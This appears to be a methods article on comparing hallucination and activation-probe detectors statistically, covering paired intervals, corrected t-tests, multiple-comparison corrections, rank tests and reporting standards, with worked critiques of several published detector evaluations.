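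Suppose two detectors score 0.87 and 0.83 on the example benchmark, each with a standard error of 0.026. Their separate 95% intervals run from 0.82 to 0.92 and from 0.78 to 0.88, so they overlap a lot. But both detectors scored the same 300 texts, and an unusually easy set of texts would have raised both AUROCs. That shared error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other:

SE of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

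Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the AUROCs over repeated datasets. With r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.026 × √0.4 = 0.016. The interval for the difference of 0.04 is 0.008 to 0.072, which excludes zero.

The gap would have to exceed 0.10, more than six standard errors of the difference, for the separate intervals not to overlap. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore strong evidence of a difference, if the evaluator computed them correctly. Overlapping intervals can occur whether or not one detector is better.

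In *PARALLAX*, an evaluation of 22 hallucination detection methods, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) call two methods statistically indistinguishable because their AUROC intervals overlap. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, a single-layer probe called SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.751 (interval 0.727 to 0.773), and their own DRIFT, which reads changes between layers, had 0.729 (0.703 to 0.753). The gap of 0.022 is 1.3 standard errors if the two AUROCs are independent and 2.8 if their correlation is 0.8. Any correlation above about 0.6 would make the gap significant at the 5% level. Two probes reading the same model's activations may well be that correlated, so deciding whether the gap is significant requires a paired interval.

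Published run-to-run standard deviations are also not enough to test a difference between two detectors, because the standard error of the difference depends on how their scores correlate across runs. Liu and Xu give standard deviations of 0.037 for the logistic probe and 0.050 for the Mahalanobis detector over their five later runs. The lead of 0.030 is 1.1 standard errors if the correlation was 0, and 2.8 if it was 0.9.

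### How often the better detector comes first

Suppose one detector has a true AUROC of 0.85 and another 0.84. On the example benchmark, the measured difference has a mean of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.0164, so the mean is 0.61 standard errors above zero. Under a normal approximation, the better detector scores higher in about 73% of fresh datasets. An evaluator who picks the higher score would choose the worse detector in the other 27%.

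| Correlation | SE of the difference | Better detector comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate test sets) | 0.037 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 89% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator would need about 2,200 texts to raise the 73% to 95%, and about 6,400 for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. With only 300 texts, the true gap would have to be about 0.046 to give the same chance.

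A short simulation extends this to five detectors. Give them true AUROCs of 0.850, 0.845, 0.840, 0.835 and 0.830. In each round, draw one normal error with a standard deviation of 0.023 and add it to all five, because they share the test texts. Then add to each detector its own error with a standard deviation of 0.012. Together these give every detector a standard error of 0.026 and every pair a correlation of 0.8. Over many rounds, the detectors come first with these frequencies, which numerical integration also gives:

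| True AUROC | Comes first |
|---|---|
| 0.850 | 47% |
| 0.845 | 27% |
| 0.840 | 15% |
| 0.835 | 7% |
| 0.830 | 3% |

The top-ranked detector is truly the best less than half the time. With four times as many texts, it would be the best 68% of the time. If the best detector instead leads four tied rivals by 0.01, it ranks first in 45% of rounds on 300 texts.

Someone who only needs a good detector loses little by choosing the winner, whose true AUROC is on average 0.005 below that of the best detector. Mistaking the winner for the best detector is more serious in a paper that explains why the winning design works, because a rerun on new texts will often produce a different winner.

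### Three tests for one dataset

The corrected resampled t-test applies Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping folds to paired differences. For KR differences from K folds and R runs, with mean d and standard deviation S,

t = d / (S × √[1/(KR) + test size/training size])

Suppose the 25 fold differences on the example benchmark have a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.035. In an ordinary paired t-test, the standard error is 0.035 / √25 = 0.007, so t is 2.9, p is 0.009 and the difference appears significant. The corrected standard error is 0.035 × √0.29 = 0.019, which makes t about 1.1 and p about 0.30. The corrected 95% interval runs from −0.019 to 0.059.

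The paired bootstrap resamples texts (or whole questions) just as the bootstrap for one detector does, but the evaluator computes both detectors' AUROCs on each draw and builds the interval from the differences. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the correlation between the AUROCs, because both are computed on the same draw. Drawing separately for each detector would lose the pairing and give an interval as wide as if the detectors had been tested on different texts.

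DeLong's paired test gives a similar answer using a formula. The evaluator calculates the same shares as for DeLong's standard error for a single detector, then subtracts each text's share under one detector from its share under the other. The variances of these differences replace the variances of the shares in the standard error formula.

In the first AUROC example, the detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on six texts. Suppose a second detector scores the same texts, giving the positives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 and the negatives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, for an AUROC of 0.78.

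| Text | Share, first detector | Share, second detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Positive 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Negative 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Negative 2 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Negative 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both sets of differences have a variance of 0.065, so the standard error is √(0.065/3 + 0.065/3) = 0.21, nearly four times the AUROC difference of 0.056.

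DeLong's test and this bootstrap keep the trained detectors fixed, so they suit a choice between two finished detectors. To compare training methods, the evaluator also has to account for variation in the training data. The corrected t-test does this approximately, while a bootstrap that repeats the training does it more directly but takes thousands of fits. After cross-validation, the evaluator should compute DeLong's shares and the bootstrapped AUROCs by comparing only texts from the same fold.

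### Testing more than one pair

Five detectors form ten pairs. If all five are equally good and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is nearly 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. On the example benchmark, with a standard error of 0.0164 for every difference, it requires these gaps:

| Comparisons | Tests | Threshold for p | Difference needed |
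|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| A new detector against four others | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.041 |
| All pairs of five | 10 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| All pairs of 22 | 231 | 0.0002 | 0.061 |

Holm's method controls the same risk as the Bonferroni correction and finds at least as many significant differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two differences are significant under Holm's method, but only the first is significant under Bonferroni.

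Neither correction helps if the evaluator tries 20 versions of a detector, keeps the best and counts only one test, because choosing the best version has already biased its score upward. The simplest remedy is to make few comparisons and fix them in advance. A paper that proposes one detector usually needs to compare it only with its strongest baselines, rather than compare every pair of detectors.

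### What three seeds on one dataset can show

Suppose an evaluator trains two detectors on the same split, with three seeds each, and finds differences of 0.011, 0.013 and 0.015. A paired t-test gives t = 11 and p = 0.008, which is good evidence that the average difference over many seeds would be positive on these training and test texts. But on the example benchmark, a difference of 0.013 is smaller than the standard error of 0.016, so it could easily reverse on a new set of 300 texts.

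Two logistic probes with fixed folds make the problem plain. Neither depends on the seed, so t is infinite, however few texts there are.

Three seeds are also a small sample for the narrower claim. If the differences were 0.005, 0.013 and 0.021, the mean would be the same but p would be 0.11.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports a gap of this size. With 400 labelled examples from Qwen2-7B, a rule based on distance to the two class means had an AUROC of 0.907, and logistic regression had 0.894. If the test set was a fifth of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, with one correct and one incorrect answer each, the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.018. The difference of 0.013 would then be 1.2 times its standard error if the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8, and 2.3 times if the correlation was 0.95. A t-test across three seeds on the same questions couldn't distinguish between these cases.

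The paper also reports that several geometric classifiers, including this rule, came within 0.02 of the linear probe on nine models. A claim that they perform equally well would require the intervals for the differences to lie between −0.02 and 0.02. Under the same assumptions, the interval extends 0.022 each way at a correlation of 0.8, which is too wide even if the measured difference is zero. At a correlation of 0.95 it extends 0.011 each way, which is narrow enough if the measured difference is below 0.009.

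### One hundred seeds per design

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used far more seeds. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The probes differ mainly in how they combine activations across the tokens of a prompt, which can be nearly a million tokens long. The main score is a test loss, a weighted average of false positive and false negative rates that gives the most weight to false positives on ordinary requests.

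They trained each design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, and reported its test loss. On average across the designs, this test loss was 0.008 lower than that of the seed with the median validation loss. The median reduction was only 0.003, since two designs with unstable results had reductions of 0.031 and 0.023, which raised the average. For one linear design, the chosen seed had a slightly higher test loss than the median seed.

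Picking the seed that did best on the test data would have lowered the loss by about 0.021 on average, but no one could legitimately do this because it requires the test labels. The choice of design mattered more than the seed. A linear probe that averages over tokens had a loss of 0.064 with its median seed, compared with 0.025 for the best design (this figure is from the text; the results table gives 0.027).

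Kramár and colleagues resampled their trained seeds to estimate how often one design would beat another if someone trained 100 new seeds of each and again kept the best on validation data. For the error bars, they fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses and drew 20,000 sets of seeds from it. An ordinary bootstrap would have been too coarse because any given seed appears in about 63% of resamples, so the same seed would keep winning.

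The design Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest attention-weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens. It beat both linear baselines in every resample and an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6%. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, in 51% of resamples, which is close to chance. It beat a variant of itself with a different final step in 48%. They say that all three leading designs significantly outperformed every baseline, but the variant beat the attention probe in only just over 91% of resamples, short of the usual 95%.

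This procedure suits anyone who would build a detector by training 100 seeds and keeping one. Someone who trains a probe once should compare typical seeds instead. The ranking may then differ if one design often fails, as XLM-RoBERTa's occasional failures showed.

The resampling leaves the test prompts unchanged, so a frequency of 1.0 means that new seeds would not change the order, but new prompts still might. On 812 long benign prompts, the false positive rate was 1.23% (10 false alarms) for the selected probe and 1.72% (14 false alarms) for the AlphaEvolve probe, a difference of four prompts.

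Kramár and colleagues did the reverse for the prompted language models in the same comparison. Those error bars reflect uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts but not variation across seeds, because they ran each model once without random sampling. The two kinds of error bar measure different sources of uncertainty, so checking whether they overlap is even less informative than usual.

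The clear wins over the linear baselines also depend on how good those baselines were. On public datasets, with activations from Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814. The logistic regression results they took from earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues had a median of 0.944 according to the text and 0.951 according to the table. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to a training set-up they had tuned for much larger probes. Their best designs beat their own linear probe by about 0.16 but beat logistic regression by only about 0.03.

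The linear baseline in the cyberattack tests was trained with the same set-up, so better tuning might have reduced its loss there too. But tuning is unlikely to explain everything. The averaging linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, and the ordinary attention probe missed 88%, probably because a short request has little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

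### Several datasets

If the claim is that one detector is better than another in general, each dataset counts as one observation. Janez Demšar recommends rank-based tests in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), because one dataset with an extreme difference can dominate a t-test.

He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two detectors. The evaluator computes the difference between the detectors' scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by absolute value, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the detectors were equally good, every pattern of signs would be equally likely.

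With five datasets there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of wins and losses. A given detector wins on all five with probability 1/32. A two-sided test also counts the other detector winning on all five, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. With six datasets the minimum is 0.031, so a result is significant only if the same detector wins on all six. With eight, a result can still be significant if the better detector has a few small losses.

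A t-test can give a lower p-value, such as p = 0.013 when the five differences are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. But it assumes that the differences are normally distributed across datasets, and five values are too few to check this. It is better to publish all five differences than to choose a test by its p-value.

For more than two detectors, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. The evaluator ranks the k detectors on each of N datasets, computes the average rank R of each one, and calculates

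χ² = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × [sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4]

A high value means that the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test can then compare each pair of detectors, allowing for the number of detectors. Two detectors differ significantly if their average ranks differ by at least q × √[k(k + 1)/(6N)], where k is the number of detectors, N is the number of datasets, and q is 2.73 for five detectors at the 5% level. With five datasets the square root is 1, so the average ranks must differ by at least 2.73 out of a possible 4. With 20 datasets, a difference of 1.36 is enough.

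For example, Kramár and colleagues' public results cover nine datasets. The AlphaEvolve design has a higher AUROC than logistic regression on seven of them, and the two are tied after rounding on the other two. With the ties left out, the Wilcoxon test gives p = 2/128 = 0.016. That probably overstates the evidence, because three of the nine tasks involve classifying news by topic and four concern moral judgements, and a design that suits one task may also suit similar ones.

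Counting results from different models as if they came from different datasets exaggerates the sample size much more. Lee and colleagues report that their method beat CLAP in all nine conditions, which would give p = 0.004 if the conditions were independent. But the nine conditions come from testing three models on the same three datasets. For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is three and the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.

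### Baselines that change the claim

A test can establish that one detector beats another without showing that the better detector's internal signal is the reason. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, using RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied material. It covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Human annotators had marked 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers as hallucinated, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two tasks.

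A rule that ignores the answer and flags everything from the data-to-text task had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a detector based on the model's attention and on changes within its layers, had an AUROC of 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version.

The published precision figures are consistent with a test set of 150 answers per task, with 123 hallucinated in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarising. The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 others (12.1%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2, which here is 0.712.

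The version of ReDeEP that scored 0.733 overall scored 0.395 within data-to-text, 0.636 within questions and 0.577 within summaries. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on distinguishing the tasks. Logistic regression on activations from the best layer reached 0.795 overall, but this score could also depend on distinguishing the tasks, since a probe identified the data-to-text task perfectly. Within the tasks, the regression scored between 0.638 and 0.690, which is better than ReDeEP on all three, though choosing the layer by its score may have helped.

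Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a control based on text alone, without activations. It measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. On HaluEval, a dataset of correct and invented answers, the control had an AUROC of 0.98 and DRIFT had 0.96. They conclude that such scores reflect differences in wording.

The control alone doesn't prove this. It has the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have, and a probe doesn't necessarily use an available shortcut. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the same data. A second experiment gives stronger evidence about DRIFT, whose AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

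The paper describes the HaluBench answers as freely generated and says the control is near chance on them, but its table gives the control 0.77. DRIFT scores 0.915 there, so its lead over the control is about 0.14, rather than the roughly 0.4 that a near-chance control would imply. The paper also says all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. If the test set was a fifth of the 500 answers, 0.39 is within the range expected by chance but 0.78 is not, so the claim that nothing works on RAGTruth needs checking.

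The detector claimed to be better can also be the simple one. Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression, at the best layer for each model and dataset, with twelve more complicated designs. None beat its average AUROC of 0.952. They built the twelve to test particular ideas, such as tracking changes across layers, and say the designs are not state-of-the-art competitors. The result suggests that those ideas added nothing on these datasets, but it doesn't show that logistic regression beats the published systems that inspired the designs.

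Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of using a nonlinear detector. Their version of SAPLMA, a small neural network, averaged 0.919, which was 0.033 below their logistic regression. That gap must come from something other than nonlinearity, such as the layer or the training, because a neural network trained at the same layer as the logistic regression differed from it by at most 0.002 in all nine conditions. The same baseline name can also refer to different detectors, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran SAPLMA as a logistic regression.

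In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes on the output of sparse autoencoders add anything to existing methods. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set. On each dataset, the researchers chose the best of several standard methods on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added the new probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. The new probes outperformed the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the results.

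On the example benchmark, an evaluator can do this by running nested cross-validation twice, once with only the old candidates and once with the new detector added. If the new detector is never selected in the inner folds, the paired difference is exactly zero. If it is selected because of a lucky validation score, the difference can be negative. Having many variants gives a detector more chances to be selected, but it doesn't inflate the test score, because the test texts play no part in selection.

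## Writing up the result and reading published tables

The evaluator of the example benchmark now has fold scores, intervals and paired differences, but readers will see only what the report contains. A complete report needs these items:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Positives and negatives, in total and per fold | The smaller class limits the precision. |
| Number of groups, and how many contain positives | Ten answers to each of 30 questions can be worth as little as 55 independent texts. |
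| Fold number of every text | Others can check for divided groups and test new detectors on the same folds. |
| Every choice (layer, pooling, penalty, score direction) and the data behind it | Choosing on test data inflates the score. |
| Number of configurations tried, including abandoned ones | Selection optimism grows with this number. |
| What changed between runs | New seeds and new splits measure different kinds of variation. |
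| How the scores were averaged | Pooling and averaging the same predictions can give different AUROCs. |
| Meaning of each plus-or-minus figure | The same 25 fold scores can give ±0.004 or ±0.055. |
| Paired differences with intervals | Separate intervals can overlap even when one detector is better. |
| Score of every text in every run | Readers can recompute the AUROCs, intervals and differences. |

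The file of individual scores is small. Each detector on the example benchmark produces 1,500 scores (300 texts in five runs), and each row also needs the text's number, group and label, as well as the run and fold. With this file, someone with a new detector can make a paired comparison without rerunning the old ones. Researchers who can't publish private or harmful texts can often still publish the scores.

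### One result, two write-ups

Suppose the evaluator compares four detectors. One is a baseline that applies logistic regression to word counts and ignores the activations. The others are a classifier based on the difference between the class means, the logistic probe, and a small neural network. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator chose the logistic probe as the reference and 0.02 as the smallest difference that matters. A bare table would look like this:

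| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.742 ± 0.006 |
| Class means | 0.847 ± 0.004 |
| Logistic probe | 0.851 ± 0.004 |
| Neural network | **0.871 ± 0.005** |

A reader would probably conclude that the neural network is best, because its lead of 0.020 is at least four times either detector's plus-or-minus figure. But those figures are standard deviations over five runs on the same 300 texts, so they leave out most of the uncertainty. A full table uses the same scores:

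| Detector | Settings tried | AUROC (95% interval) | Difference from logistic probe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 4 | 0.742 (0.66 to 0.82) | −0.109 (−0.187 to −0.031) |
| Class means | 32 | 0.847 (0.79 to 0.91) | −0.004 (−0.017 to 0.009) |
| Logistic probe | 128 | 0.851 (0.79 to 0.91) | reference |
| Neural network | 128 | 0.871 (0.81 to 0.93) | 0.020 (−0.019 to 0.059) |

Three sentences of text would accompany it:

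> Each detector scored the same 300 texts, 100 positive and 200 negative, each from a different question. Scoring used five runs of stratified five-fold cross-validation, with new folds and seeds in every run, and all settings were chosen on inner folds. AUROCs are unweighted means over the 25 folds, and the 95% intervals use the Nadeau-Bengio correction for overlapping data. The logistic probe outperformed word counts and matched the class-means classifier to within 0.02 AUROC, but the data do not show whether the neural network is better than the logistic probe.

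The results do not show that the neural network is best, because it could be clearly better than the logistic probe or slightly worse. The logistic probe's advantage over word counts remains significant after Bonferroni correction, with a p-value of about 0.008 against a threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons. It would be too strong to claim that the logistic probe's true AUROC is above 0.80, since the interval starts at 0.79.

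"No significant difference" would be accurate for both the class-means classifier and the neural network, but the evidence about them differs. The whole interval for the class-means classifier lies between −0.02 and 0.02, so the evaluator can call it a tie and state the margin. The interval for the neural network extends to 0.059, so "not resolved with 300 texts" describes it better. Bolding the highest score would hide this difference, so it is better not to.

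### Reporting a single run

Some detectors take so long to train that the evaluator can afford only one run. That run still has a standard error, because the test texts are a sample. Suppose the evaluator trains a large detector once on 240 texts and tests it on the other 60. The result could read:

> One detector, trained once, had an AUROC of 0.85 on 60 held-out texts (20 positive). The 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.93 includes variation from the choice of test texts, but not from the split or the training seed.

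This interval comes from the Hanley-McNeil formula on the logit scale, and computing it requires no extra training. It is wide, but a table that gave only "0.85" would leave readers to guess the uncertainty.

### How to read a published table

A reader who has only the paper can still make a rough check:

1. Find the number of positives and negatives in the test data.
2. Estimate the standard error with the Hanley-McNeil formula, taking each class in turn as the positive one, and keep the larger value.
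3. Work out what the plus-or-minus figure measures. If it is far below the estimated standard error, it probably shows variation between seeds or runs on the same texts.
4. Look for choices made on the test data. A "best layer" in a paper that mentions no validation data is a common sign.
5. Divide the claimed gap by the standard error. For two detectors tested on the same texts, a gap above about 1.3 standard errors is significant if their AUROCs have a correlation of at least 0.8. A gap below 0.6 is not significant even at a correlation of 0.95.

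If the gap is between 0.6 and 1.3 standard errors, the answer depends on a correlation that papers rarely report. The neural network's lead in the bare table is 0.77 standard errors, so it falls in this range. The thresholds are also for a single comparison and don't account for variation in training, so a gap just above 1.3 is only weak evidence.

Papers often give the total number of test examples but not the number in each class. If the test set is small, a reader can sometimes work out the class sizes from the scores, because AUROC times the number of positive-negative pairs must be a whole number or end in one half. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. One dataset, a set of programming tasks named HumanEval, had 33 test examples for Llama-3.2-3B. The AUROCs include 0.6696, 0.7261 and 0.7783, which are 154, 167 and 179 divided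 by 230, rounded to four decimal places. The only class sizes that add up to 33 and multiply to 230 are 10 and 23.

For the version of SAPLMA that scored 0.7783, the larger Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.096. The published bootstrap interval of 0.56 to 0.94 corresponds to a standard error of 0.098, so in this case the reader's rough estimate is almost as good as one based on the individual scores.

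### Perfect scores at the first layer

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) reports AUROCs of 1.000 at very early layers. For each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained an "honest" version on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong answers. Both versions used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Zolfaghari then trained a logistic probe to tell the two versions' activations apart.

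The probe's best AUROC was 1.000 for four of the models. Llama-3.1-8B had this score from the first layer, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B from the second, and Gemma-2-9B from the third. The best AUROC for Pythia-1.4B was 0.9997, at layer 23. Only Gemma-2-2B was run with three seeds.

The paper gives only maximum sample sizes, which were 500 to 800 answers per class, depending on the model. The actual counts may be lower because Zolfaghari also dropped every answer of ten tokens or fewer. The usual standard error is zero at an AUROC of 1, so a reader needs the worst-case lower limit instead. That limit is 0.994 with 500 independent positives and 0.97 with 100, so sampling error is too small to explain the result.

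On questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions that the probes had not trained on, the AUROC for Gemma-2-2B had a standard deviation of 0.002 over three seeds. This plus-or-minus figure can't be applied to the four models with one seed each. It is also unclear what the seed changed. The original Gemma-2-2B, without any adapter, had AUROCs of 0.746, 0.720 and 0.724 under the three seeds. Fine-tuning can't have caused those differences, so the seed probably also affected the choice of questions or the folds.

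Zolfaghari chose the best layer using the same cross-validation scores that the paper reports. On samples of this size, this would inflate the reported AUROC by around 0.01. That matters little here because fine-tuning raised the AUROC by 0.16 to 0.28, from the original models' best scores of between 0.720 and 0.838.

The paper's descriptions of the data split are inconsistent. In the methods section, grouping by question is an additional check that lowered AUROC by at most 0.019. According to an appendix, all reported results already used grouped folds, with each group made up of near-identical activation vectors. Dividing matched correct and wrong answers between folds tends to lower AUROC, so it is unlikely to cause perfect scores, but having copies of the same vector in both the training and test data could raise AUROC.

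The main problem is that the AUROC of 1.000 could mean only that the probe detected which adapter had processed the text. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these apart too, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer onward. An adapter changes the calculations in every layer, including the first, so it can make the activations distinguishable whatever the model has learned.

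Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from this trace because the two probes' directions hardly overlap, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05 for every model. This is weak evidence, since each pair of adapters may differ along its own direction. Even if the honesty probe only recognised adapters, its direction need not match the control probe's.

A better test would be to train the probe on one honest-dishonest pair of adapters and test it on another pair, trained with a different seed. A probe that only recognises particular adapters should fail. Gemma-2-2B already has three such pairs, but the paper doesn't report this test. It gives control results for all three seeds, but they are identical to four decimal places, which suggests they come from a single experiment.

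On reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. With 106 examples at each level of rewording, the standard error is about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on whether the 106 examples are the total or the number in each class. The fall is far too large to be chance, and most of the scores are compatible with 0.5. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depends on the wording of the questions. But the probes for four of the models scored at least 0.993 on MMLU, whose questions differ from TruthfulQA's much more than paraphrases do. Zolfaghari notes that the adapters in the rewording test may have had a different configuration because the original computing environment was lost. If the adapters changed between training and testing the probe, that alone could explain the fall.

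Pythia-1.4B's AUROC of 0.913 on MMLU is lower than the other models' by more than chance would explain, since its standard error is about 0.012 with 300 answers per class. But Pythia had a different training configuration and only one seed, so the gap doesn't show that smaller models generalise worse.

A reader can conclude that the activations of these pairs of models are almost perfectly separable, but not that the probes detect dishonesty or would work on another model trained in the same way. Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the models knew the right answers, and recommends the adapter control for all studies that compare fine-tuned models.

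### What OpenHalDet standardises

Different papers usually test their detectors on different models, prompts and labels, so their published scores are hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested all 16 detectors on the same generated answers, with the same labels from GPT-4o-mini and the same stratified split (60% training, 20% validation, 20% test). They ran the full comparison on four models and part of it on a fifth. Detectors that need several answers to each prompt all used the same five.

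Li and colleagues give no intervals in their main tables and used a single seed for all experiments. An appendix gives 95% bootstrap intervals for ten detectors on seven datasets, all with Llama-3.2-3B. On the 154 test examples from TruthfulQA, the three best detectors scored 0.753, 0.752 and 0.740, with intervals about 0.15 wide, which is too wide to rank the three. Li and colleagues state that the intervals account only for the finite test set, not for variation from new answers, new labels, retraining or resampling.

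The scores also appear to be biased upward. None of the AUROCs in the main table is below 0.5, although several detectors score close to chance. Li and colleagues describe fixing each detector's score direction on the full test set before computing the intervals. If they reverse any score below 0.5, a useless detector would average about 0.59 on a test set with 10 examples of one class and 23 of the other. The ICR Probe detector scored 0.583 on HumanEval with Llama-3.2-3B, which is no evidence that it works there.

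Small datasets also affect overall comparisons between detectors. Averaged over all 17 datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, a detector called MIND leads SAPLMA by 0.009. Without HumanEval, which has 33 test examples, the lead would be 0.016.

### What reporting standards ask for

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers that omit it. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. "No" is acceptable with a good reason, and the instructions give the example of error bars that would take too much computation. The limitations item also covers whether authors tested their approach on only a few datasets or with only a few runs.

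Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, compares earlier versions of the checklist. The 2021 version included a question about whether authors had reported error bars, "e.g., with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". By 2023 the checklist also mentioned other information about statistical significance. Recht thinks the 2021 question is a reasonable way to check whether a result is stable but objects to the growing statistical demands.

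The random seed is a poor example of a source of run-to-run variance for hidden-state detectors, because a study of logistic probes could truthfully report varying the seed and still have an error bar of zero.

The REFORMS checklist, for scientific studies that use machine learning, is more specific. *REFORMS*, the *Science Advances* article that introduced it, describes it as a consensus of 19 researchers from several fields. In *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues list 32 items. Under their guidelines, authors report the number of examples in each class and the number of distinct individuals those examples come from. Other items cover the folds, the method of choosing a model, the range of settings, and related or duplicate examples in the training and test data. Authors must also explain how they calculated their uncertainty estimates.

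An evaluator who completed the REFORMS checklist would cover most of the reporting list above. The checklist has no separate items for paired differences, per-example scores or the number of abandoned configurations, so the evaluator would need to add those.

### Does full reporting cost too much?

Repeated runs and corrected intervals are practical even for quick exploratory work with probes, because most of the effort goes into producing the data, not analyzing it. For the example benchmark, the activations of all 32 layers take up about 79 megabytes at 16-bit precision, with one pooled vector per text and layer. Once they are saved, five runs with fixed settings take 25 seconds, and five runs with nested selection take 3.6 hours unattended.

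Li and colleagues measured similar differences in running time. For up to 100 examples, SAPLMA took 4.6 seconds on average. MIND took 84 seconds including the time to prepare its activations, but the detector itself ran in only 0.5 seconds. Most detectors that needed five extra answers per example took over seven minutes. Li and colleagues say that a fuller analysis of uncertainty would require repeating the whole pipeline, which takes a lot of computation. That is true for new answers and labels, but they could have redrawn the splits for probes on stored activations with little computation.

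The objection is stronger when each run needs new generations, human labels or a long training job. It is then reasonable to report a single run with an interval for the test set, and to answer "no" on the NeurIPS checklist with an explanation.

Early experiments with probes don't need the full table either. Someone who tries 20 ideas in an afternoon can note the class counts, one standard error and the number of ideas, and save the complete evaluation for the idea that looks best. If all 20 ideas were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the winner's AUROC on the example benchmark would be about 0.022 too high, so the complete evaluation should use new texts if possible. They should count the ideas as they go, because the count can't be recovered from the saved activations later.
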